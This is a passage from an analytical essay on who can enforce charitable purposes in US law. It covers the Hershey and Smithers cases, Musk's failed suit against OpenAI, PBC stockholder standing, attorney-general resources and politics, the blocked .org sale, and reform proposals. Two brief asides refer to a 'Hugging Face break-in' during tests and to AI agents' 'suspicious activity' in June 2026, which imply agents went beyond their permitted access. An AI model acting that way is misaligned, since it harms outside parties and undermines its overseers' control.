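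Pennsylvania's attorney general appealed alongside the school and the trust company. Attorneys general from several other states filed briefs against the alumni, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007). The state supreme court unanimously ruled against the alumni in Justice Eakin's *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006). Eakin noted that the trust deed never mentioned the association and that children stopped being beneficiaries when they graduated. He wrote that the association itself "loses nothing and gains nothing" in the case. He called its concern commendable but said that concern is not a legal interest and that the Hersheys had not created a "shadow board" of graduates. In February 2007 the court refused to rehear the case.

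After this decision, a special interest under Pennsylvania law means something like a role in running the charity or a building that the plaintiff could lose. Long involvement and detailed knowledge are not enough. This rule keeps the exception predictable, but it produced a poor result here. The alumni, who were not asking to manage the school, wanted to know why the attorney general had given up an agreement that his office had negotiated after a long investigation. Eakin told them to take their dismay to the attorney general.

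If a future attorney general agreed to end California's memorandum with OpenAI, critics such as the campaign group Not For Private Gain would probably also lack standing to challenge the decision in court.

### Donors and authorized plaintiffs

Traditionally, a donor who had completed a gift had no more right to enforce its terms than a stranger. The Connecticut Supreme Court applied that rule in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given the university about $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. The foundation alleged that its money had gone into general funds. The court dismissed the case because the foundation had not reserved any right to control the money or get it back.

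A New York appeals court took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center, and the hospital bought a mansion to house it. After he died, the hospital decided to sell the building. It also admitted moving millions of dollars from the center's endowment into its general funds. The attorney general negotiated a settlement that Smithers's widow thought too lenient, and the court let her sue on behalf of his estate. It reasoned that a donor is often more alert than the state to the misuse of a particular gift.

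Connecticut's rule is easier to apply, and a careful donor can avoid it by including a right to sue in the terms of the gift. But a second plaintiff is useful in cases like Smithers's, where his widow objected to something the attorney general had been prepared to accept.

Legal opinion has moved toward New York's view. The American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law expressly denied standing to the settlor, or creator, of a trust, but its 2012 version grants it. California's courts had already let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation in 2005 over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery. The gift agreement named other medical schools that would receive the money if UCLA broke the conditions.

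An attorney general can also let a private person, called a *relator*, sue in the state's name. In California, the applicant submits a proposed complaint, and the attorney general decides whether the case should go ahead. The relator pays for the case, but the attorney general can take it over or end it. This arrangement helps when the attorney general has too little money or staff, but not when the attorney general doesn't want the case brought.

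### Musk's claim against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space. He left its board in February 2018 and was neither a director nor an officer when he sued, so he had to base his right to sue on his gifts.

Musk claimed that he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. He argued that these conditions created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman breached it by building a business for private profit. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He filed again in federal court in August, with far more claims. The judge dismissed about half of them before the parties exchanged evidence.

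On March 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. No contract or gift document set out Musk's conditions, Courthouse News reported, so he had to rely on emails. She called whether those emails had created a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. There was also evidence that Musk himself had once considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

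But the judge added that if a trust existed, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025), and she offered an early trial. Stanford law professor Joe Grundfest told Piedmont Exedra (*Injunction malfunction*, 2025) that the ruling was really a win for Musk. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general got the credit, but the federal judge's warning must have added to the pressure.

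Neither attorney general supported Musk. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the restructuring and might act herself, but she took no side on his request. California's Rob Bonta declined to join the case in April 2025, and his office wrote that it did not see how the suit served the public interest. Both states let the restructuring go ahead that October, but their decisions did not bind Musk, and his case continued.

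### The ruling on standing

OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment to end the case before trial, arguing that California had never adopted the newer rule on settlors and that Musk had not given the money to OpenAI directly. Some of it went through another charity that sponsored OpenAI in its early days. The rest came from *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity run by a firm such as Fidelity or Vanguard. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still advise where to send it.

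Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She found that California's courts had been following the newer summary of trust law, and that Musk had standing both as a settlor and because of his special interest in the gifts. He had advised the funds to pay OpenAI, and they did. She reasoned that if donors lost standing by using an intermediary, nobody could enforce a large number of charitable gifts.

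She also held that Section 5142 applies to OpenAI, even though it is a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets are in California.

OpenAI had a stronger argument about the purpose of the gifts. Under the rules Gonzalez Rogers was applying, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose does. She compared Musk's conditions to a donation to a hospital "to support medical research", which counts as specific even though research hospitals do research anyway. But medical research is only part of what a hospital does, whereas almost any donor to a nonprofit could say they gave on the condition that it stay a nonprofit. If that condition is specific enough, many ordinary donors might be able to sue, which the traditional rule was meant to prevent. She answered that Musk still had to prove he had attached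 the conditions, and she left that question for trial.

Her decision doesn't bind other judges, and California's own courts could still disagree with it.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board, an end to the company's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner (*Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The nine-person jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its findings.

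Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, counted from when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. Since he filed in August 2024, his claim was too late if he had reason to know before August 2021. *Musk v. Altman* sets out most of the relevant history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony |
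| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" and makes his last payment |
| **August 2021** | **Three years before the federal suit** |
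| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023. Some evidence supports him. In 2019 Altman told him that investors "should never expect a profit", and nothing suggests Altman mentioned how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. But Musk's public comment of September 2020 suggests that he already had suspicions.

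On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

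No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, or even whether Musk's gifts created a trust.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. On May 26, his lawyers were still preparing the appeal and a possible second trial on antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). News outlets do not seem to have reported a filing since then. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when.

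The deadline that barred Musk's claims does not apply to the state. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim about the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's technology could remain open until about 2029.

### What stockholders of a PBC can enforce

OpenAI's business is now a Delaware PBC, and Delaware lets only stockholders sue if a PBC's directors fail to balance profit against the company's public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so a user harmed by a chatbot could sue over the injury but not over the company's neglect of its mission.

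Stockholders can bring such a suit only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, that would be $25 billion worth, which only a handful of investors could hold. Once a company lists its shares on a national stock exchange, the threshold becomes 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public offering would therefore give thousands of investors the right to sue.

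Stockholders would still find it hard to win. A director's balancing decision stands if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must usually have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, so an advocacy group generally could not wait for a scandal and then buy shares in order to sue. Any damages normally go to the company.

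A stockholder could also argue that directors broke OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety, and that the 2 percent threshold doesn't apply because the mission-only rule involves no balancing. Delaware courts do not seem to have decided such a case.

It is harder to find a stockholder who wants to enforce the mission. Suppose that releasing a model early would make OpenAI $10 billion richer but cause $30 billion of harm to people who could never recover damages from the company. An investor with 2 percent of the company would gain $200 million from the release and suffer hardly any of the harm. A charity that exists to benefit humanity should oppose the release, but the investor would have no financial reason to, and might sue if the directors delayed it.

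Stockholders and the charity share an interest when recklessness costs the company money. If the Hugging Face break-in led to large penalties, for example, investors might sue the directors for failing to supervise the tests. The OpenAI Foundation could also sue as a stockholder, but it can replace the directors without going to court.

### Would it help to let more people sue?

Musk's case made public facts that the two states' agreements did not. Most importantly, it showed that in February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, and that one of the aims was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". OpenAI did not announce such a plan publicly until almost three years later. Jennings and Bonta may have seen the same documents during their reviews, but they did not publish them.

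Other documents concern the price. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, investors and employees were entitled to more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any remaining profits. Microsoft's 2023 investment could return up to $60 billion, and that limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. These figures show that the nonprofit's claim was becoming less valuable, which makes its exchange of that claim for stock in October 2025 look somewhat better for the charity. They do not show what the claim was worth at the time.

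Brockman's private notes from 2017 attracted more attention than any other documents. He wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions", and that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they became a for-profit company three months later. In another note he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from" Musk. The notes are good evidence that OpenAI's founders misled a donor, but weaker evidence of harm to the public, since Brockman was mainly worried about what they owed Musk.

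These benefits must be weighed against the plaintiff's motive. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and tried to buy the nonprofit's assets during the case. OpenAI called him "a frustrated commercial competitor" trying to slow it down. Removing Altman would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the charity, and even an unsuccessful suit can distract a rival and frighten its investors.

Gonzalez Rogers sensibly separated the question of motive from whether the claim was true, since a bad motive doesn't make a claim false. But motive affects who will use a right to sue. The Hershey alumni had knowledge and no commercial interest, but they would have struggled to pay for a case as large as Musk's. Musk could afford three weeks of trial partly because he had so much to gain. If courts simply let more people sue, competitors and very rich donors would probably bring most of the large cases.

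Judges could reduce that risk by requiring a plaintiff to ask the attorney general to act first, sending any money recovered to the charity, and refusing remedies that mainly help a competitor. The test that Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court used in 2005 would help, because it considers whether the attorney general is effective and how the plaintiff is connected to the charity. The alumni could have met such conditions much more easily than Musk.

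At OpenAI, the most promising private plaintiffs are the nonprofit's own directors. If Gonzalez Rogers is right that Section 5142 applies, any one of the eleven could sue over a breach of charitable trust without first winning a vote. That includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have no seat on the company's board.

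## What decides whether an attorney general acts?

Private suits reach only a few charities, so enforcement mostly depends on whether an attorney general takes up a case. Most state offices have too few people to search for violations themselves, so they act when they learn of a case through a complaint, a news report or a proposed deal. Elected attorneys general also have reason to prefer cases that local voters care about, often those involving jobs or familiar institutions. Once an attorney general acts, the charity usually settles before a judge decides whether the state was right.

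### How many people supervise charities

Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) made the first systematic study of the offices that do this work, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organization. They surveyed 61 offices in 2013 and 2014, heard back from 92 percent, and interviewed officials at 39. About 355 lawyers, accountants, investigators and support staff worked on charities across 48 states and other jurisdictions.

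Thirty-one percent of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post for charities, and just over half had fewer than three. Only nine had ten or more. Much of the work has little to do with nonprofits that control companies. When asked what they enforced most often, 62 percent of officials named fundraising abuses and 36 percent named the way boards run their charities.

A small office matters less in a state with few charities, but the larger offices were stretched too. Brody, in *Whose Public?* (2004), reports figures that Michigan's charity office gave state auditors in 2002:

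| State | Lawyers for charities | Registered charities per lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 10 | 8,200 |
| New Hampshire | 1 | 6,000 |
| Massachusetts | 7 | 5,857 |
| Michigan | 1 | 4,125 |
| New York | 18 | 2,222 |
| Minnesota | 3 | 1,834 |
| Ohio | 8 | 375 |

The states do not all register the same kinds of charity, so the comparison is rough. But a California lawyer who spent one hour on each charity in his or her share would have needed about four years to finish. New York's charities bureau was still tracking some 40,000 organizations on index cards.

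The gap looks even wider in dollars. If each of the 355 people cost $150,000 a year, a generous guess for many states, the country spent about $53 million a year supervising charities. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in its company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, roughly 2,400 times as much.

These staffing figures are more than ten years old, though 53 percent of the offices told Lott and her colleagues that their size had not changed since 2008. Lott has since led work on an index that scores states on more than 40 charity rules, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Report on State Charity Regulation Touches Off Debate*. Such an index measures how much the law lets officials do, not how many officials there are. The 2016 survey did not measure how much enforcement each office carried out, so Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more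 than others?* suggests only that resources "might be an important correlate" of enforcement.

Staffing was not the problem in one Pennsylvania case. The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy told charities it could double their money in six months. State officials knew about the scheme for some 23 months before it collapsed in 1995. A legislative commission concluded that they had been too deferential to the founder, who had cultivated rich and well-connected people.

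An attorney general can also find money for a case that is important enough. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to review OpenAI. A small staff is therefore a bigger obstacle to discovering problems than to pursuing well-known ones. A charity that neglects a company it controls may never attract attention.

### The pull of local interests

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor. Brody argues that this gives them bad incentives to avoid cases that would make powerful enemies and to intervene in popular cases where the board has only made a business decision they dislike. Hawaii's Margery Bronster made powerful enemies when she took on the Bishop Estate, and she lost her post. Brody thinks an attorney general should correct wrongdoing by a charity's managers but leave their good-faith decisions alone.

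Her main complaint is *parochialism*, the habit of treating a charity's money as if it belonged to the place where the charity is based. A charity may serve people anywhere, but the official who supervises it answers to the voters of one state. If that official favors local people, no other state regulator is responsible for protecting everyone else.

In Illinois, for example, some directors of the Terra Foundation, which ran a museum of American art in Chicago, wanted in 2000 to discuss moving it to Washington, D.C. Two other directors sued to stop them, and the attorney general joined the suit on their side, although the foundation's articles did not confine it to Illinois and it also ran a museum in France. Under a 2001 settlement, all the directors had to step down, most of the board had to live in Illinois for at least 25 years, and the art had to stay in the state for 50 years. Two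 years later the new board announced that it would close the Chicago museum and lend its most important works to the Art Institute of Chicago. Brody had advised the directors who lost, which is a reason to read her account with some care, but the terms of the settlement are not in dispute.

The disagreement is partly about who owns charitable property. In the Hershey case, Judge Morgan wrote that property given to charity is "in a measure public property". In *How Public Is Private Philanthropy*, published by a donors' group, Brody and Tyler (2022) argue that state oversight does not rest on any claim that charities' assets belong to the public. If they are right, an attorney general can insist that trustees follow the charity's purpose but cannot redirect the benefits to the state's residents.

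### Fisher's campaign

Mike Fisher's fight against the Hershey sale fits Brody's theory well. He said his campaign for governor played no part in it, but within weeks the campaign was running a commercial that credited him with "saving 6,000 more critical jobs". Brody writes that he "practically treated the Hershey assets as his election campaign funds". His Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, answered with an advertisement accusing Fisher's office of having told the trustees to sell. Rendell won the election by 53 percent to 44.

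Since both candidates opposed the sale, Fisher's personal ambition explains less than it seems to. Almost anyone running for statewide office would have taken the same side. Campaign money gave Fisher a reason to side with the trust, but he opposed it anyway. According to Progressive Grocer's *Judge Hears Hershey Sale Opponents Today*, activists pointed out that he had accepted at least $60,000 from a law firm that represented the trust, and they asked him to step aside.

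The timing of the conflict-of-interest agreement that the Hershey alumni later tried to restore also suggests that the election may have influenced Fisher. His office signed the agreement on July 31, 2002, fourteen weeks before the election, and agreed to largely undo it on June 27, 2003, when he was no longer campaigning. But ten of the board's members had left in the meantime, and Fisher may simply have trusted their successors. He presented the new version as a protection against conflicts.

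During the appeal over the sale, a judge asked Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, why the attorney general's office would manage the money better than the trustees and their experts. Pappert answered that "we're managing different clients", and that his was the public. Brody objects to the position Pappert candidly described, because the school's trustees were supposed to have only one client.

### Jobs and headquarters in the OpenAI memorandum

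California's agreement with OpenAI also reflects local interests. Six of the nine introductory paragraphs of the California Attorney General's memorandum describe how OpenAI and California benefit each other, including "over a billion dollars of positive economic impact" a year. OpenAI must give the same notice to move its headquarters out of the state as to change its mission.

But the OpenAI memorandum's paragraphs about hiring and tax revenue come before the words "It is therefore agreed", so they describe OpenAI's plans and do not set any number of jobs. The promise to keep the headquarters in California is binding, but OpenAI may leave if that would better serve the mission or if the directors' legal duties require it. The memorandum therefore puts the charity's interest ahead of keeping the headquarters in California if the two conflict, whereas at Hershey the attorney general put the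 town ahead of the charity's interest in selling.

Brody's theory also predicts that California gave up something valuable in return for the promise about OpenAI's headquarters. There is little sign of that, since Delaware obtained almost the same terms without such a promise. The comparison is imperfect because the two states negotiated at the same time. Still, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, which an official concerned only with keeping a large employer happy would have avoided.

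### The case for elected officials

The law professor Mark Sidel, whom Brody quotes, defends Fisher's choices as "not necessarily inappropriate". He argues that Americans have chosen to leave charity enforcement to elected officials, who have to take public opinion into account. Voters can remove an attorney general who neglects or bullies charities, but they cannot remove the Hershey school's trustees.

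Local benefit can also be part of a charity's purpose. People in Gregory, South Dakota, gave money for a local hospital, and it would be strange to call their attorney general parochial for trying to keep the hospital's value in the town. Brody concedes that many donors think locally, but she objects to officials who assume a local purpose that the donor never stated.

Judges sometimes catch that mistake. New York's attorney general once opposed moving Sailors' Snug Harbor, a retirement home for seamen, from Staten Island to North Carolina. The judge allowed the move, noting that in recent years fewer than 15 percent of the residents had been living in New York City before they entered the home.

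Elections are a reasonable check on an attorney general when a charity's beneficiaries and the voters are mostly the same people. They work badly for OpenAI, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. Only about one in every eight thousand people lives in Delaware, and the rest cannot vote out its attorney general if she represents them poorly. Even in Delaware, few voters are likely to choose an attorney general based on how she supervises an AI company.

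### Why so few cases reach a ruling

Both sides usually want to settle. The state saves money and gets a result it can announce. The charity avoids publicity that could frighten away donors, staff and business partners. Among the offices that Lott and her colleagues surveyed, 98 percent said they used correspondence to enforce the law and 88 percent said they used settlements, compared with 79 percent that used formal litigation such as injunctions. These figures count every office that uses a method, however rarely, so they probably understate how rare lawsuits are.

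A charity may pay to settle a case even when it is winning. In August 2003 a North Dakota judge dismissed the attorney general's claim to the money from Banner Health's nursing homes there. The state appealed, and in December Banner settled for $1 million, citing the "expense, time, and risk" of continuing. Settling could have saved Banner money even if it was right about the law.

Settlements give charities quick, practical results but leave the limits of the attorney general's power unclear. After the Hershey case, a future attorney general can make Fisher's argument again, and a board facing it can't be sure whether it would succeed.

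### How a letter helped to stop the sale of .org

California's attorney general helped block one sale without filing a lawsuit. Every internet address ending in .org depends on a central registry, which a nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry (PIR) has run since 2003. In November 2019 its parent, a nonprofit called the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The deal would have made PIR a for-profit company and required it to repay a $360 million loan that helped finance the purchase.

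The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names. ICANN's contract with PIR barred it from unreasonably withholding that consent. Attorney General Xavier Becerra had no direct authority over Ethos, but he supervised California charities, including ICANN. He subpoenaed ICANN in January 2020. ICANN and PIR postponed the deadline for a decision five times, partly to give him time to finish his review.

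Two days before the ICANN board's planned decision on April 17, Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, urged it to refuse the takeover. He argued that PIR had won the registry because of its commitments to noncommercial users, and that Ethos had not explained which new services would earn enough to repay the loan. If the business failed, he warned, groups such as the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders could suffer. He reminded ICANN that its articles committed it to the global public interest, and he promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits.

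The board put off its decision again and then refused consent on April 30. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) call the letter "one aspect of support" for the refusal and add that it did not decide the matter alone. That is plausible, because the directors had their own objections to the debt and to Ethos's lack of experience. They also doubted that a proposed council to protect users would be independent, because PIR's board would have had to approve its members. But Becerra had made consent much riskier for them, and his letter was probably an important reason they refused.

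A letter was enough here because ICANN had not yet decided and could say no by leaving things as they were. If PIR sued it for refusing unreasonably, ICANN could point to the letter to show that its regulator had found serious problems with the sale. If ICANN consented, it risked a fight with that regulator, which Domain Name Wire thought could spread beyond this deal. Its reputation was also at stake, since protesters had gathered outside its offices and hundreds of nonprofits opposed the sale.

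Delay also cost Ethos money. The original deadline was January 19 and the last one was May 4, 106 days later. If the investors could have earned 8 percent a year elsewhere, holding $1.13 billion ready for that long cost them about $26 million. They also had to keep their lenders interested while the pandemic disrupted the economy.

An attorney general's letter is much weaker when the recipient doesn't need a decision from that office. The Hershey trustees needed nobody's consent to sell their shares, so persuasion failed and Fisher had to get an injunction. OpenAI took a letter from the attorneys general about chatbots seriously in September 2025, when it still needed them not to oppose its restructuring. A year after the restructuring, Bonta complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas were thin.

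The refusal kept the registry under a nonprofit's control, but it left the Internet Society dependent on a single business. PIR had given the society about $48 million in 2018. A $1 billion endowment would have produced about the same amount if the society spent 5 percent of it each year. Hershey's trustees had a similar reason to sell, but control of .org, unlike control of Hershey, was closely connected to a charitable purpose. PIR existed to serve noncommercial users, and ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices in 2019. Ethos offered to limit increases until 2027, but after that the charities that used .org would have had to trust a company that needed to repay its investors.

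Ethos said the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Supporters of the sale complained that California was meddling in a global organization, according to Domain Name Wire. Yet Becerra was mostly defending people outside California, which counts against the idea that state officials always favor their own residents. This was easy for him because no California factory or museum was at stake.

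### Four ways to strengthen enforcement

**Court approval of sales of control.** A state could require a charity to get a judge's permission before giving up control of a company, as New York already does before a charity sells substantially all its assets. The state would then have to defend its position in public, and the judge's reasons would guide later boards. The best time for this review is after the parties sign a contract but before it takes effect. Steven Nickol, a Pennsylvania legislator, supported that approach in 2002 but opposed Fisher's final bill because he could not see how a court would judge the economics of a deal that had not been negotiated.

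The law would have to define control carefully. In *Nathan Littauer Hospital Association v. Spitzer*, a New York hospital wanted to transfer its members' power to another organization. The attorney general claimed a right to review the change, but the court held that changing the membership was not a sale of assets. A law that covered only large asset sales could miss OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control but might have little market value.

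The main cost of requiring a judge's approval before a sale is lower bids, because bidders have to wait and the judge may refuse. On a $10 billion sale, a 2 percent discount would cost the seller $200 million. A local judge may also share the town's loyalties. Even so, requiring approval is probably the best protection for control, because a court can rarely restore control after a sale.

**Review fees.** California's memorandum with OpenAI charges the charity for the state's review of major changes. Such fees help a small office face a rich company's lawyers, but the memorandum's fees do not cover routine supervision, so they would not have paid for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They also take money from the charity, and an attorney general who doesn't pay the bill has less reason to keep it small. A better rule would charge the company or the buyer and set a limit in advance.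 A limit of one ten-thousandth of the OpenAI Foundation's original stake, for example, would be $13 million, about a quarter of what the whole country spends on charity supervision each year, by the rough estimate above.

A standing independent monitor with access to a company's records could check its conduct every month instead of waiting for a scandal. At OpenAI, a monitor with technical training might have asked in June 2026 whether the safety committee knew about the agents' suspicious activity. But the monitor at Mission Hospital did not prevent a lawsuit, and a monitor who can only report is of little use if nobody acts on the reports. Companies also worry about leaks, and a monitor who depends on the company for fees and information may become too friendly with it.

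A court could reduce that last danger by choosing the monitor itself. When Minnesota's attorney general wanted to put someone on the board of HealthPartners, a nonprofit health organization, a judge made that person a special administrator instead, and HealthPartners accepted. A court-appointed monitor would probably add more to the oversight of conduct than any of the other proposals, if the monitor could take urgent problems straight to the judge.

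England and Wales have a national Charity Commission that registers charities, investigates them and can suspend or remove trustees itself, subject to appeal. Americans have proposed something similar for decades. In 2003 the law professor James Fishman suggested local commissions of fifteen unpaid citizens working under the attorney general's guidance, with the governor choosing eight and the attorney general seven. These commissions would bring more people into oversight, but the same politicians would choose them, and unpaid volunteers would struggle to supervise a company like OpenAI.

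A professional commission in each state could build expertise, and its members would not have to run for office. But it would still represent only one state, and it would need a budget that legislators have rarely been willing to give the existing offices. A federal commission could look after beneficiaries everywhere, which best answers Brody's complaint. But it would move power away from the states, whose courts have developed most of charity law, and a mistake or a political appointment at the top would affect the whole country. Brody also warns that any new regulator would have its own priorities and would regulate some charities too much and others too little.
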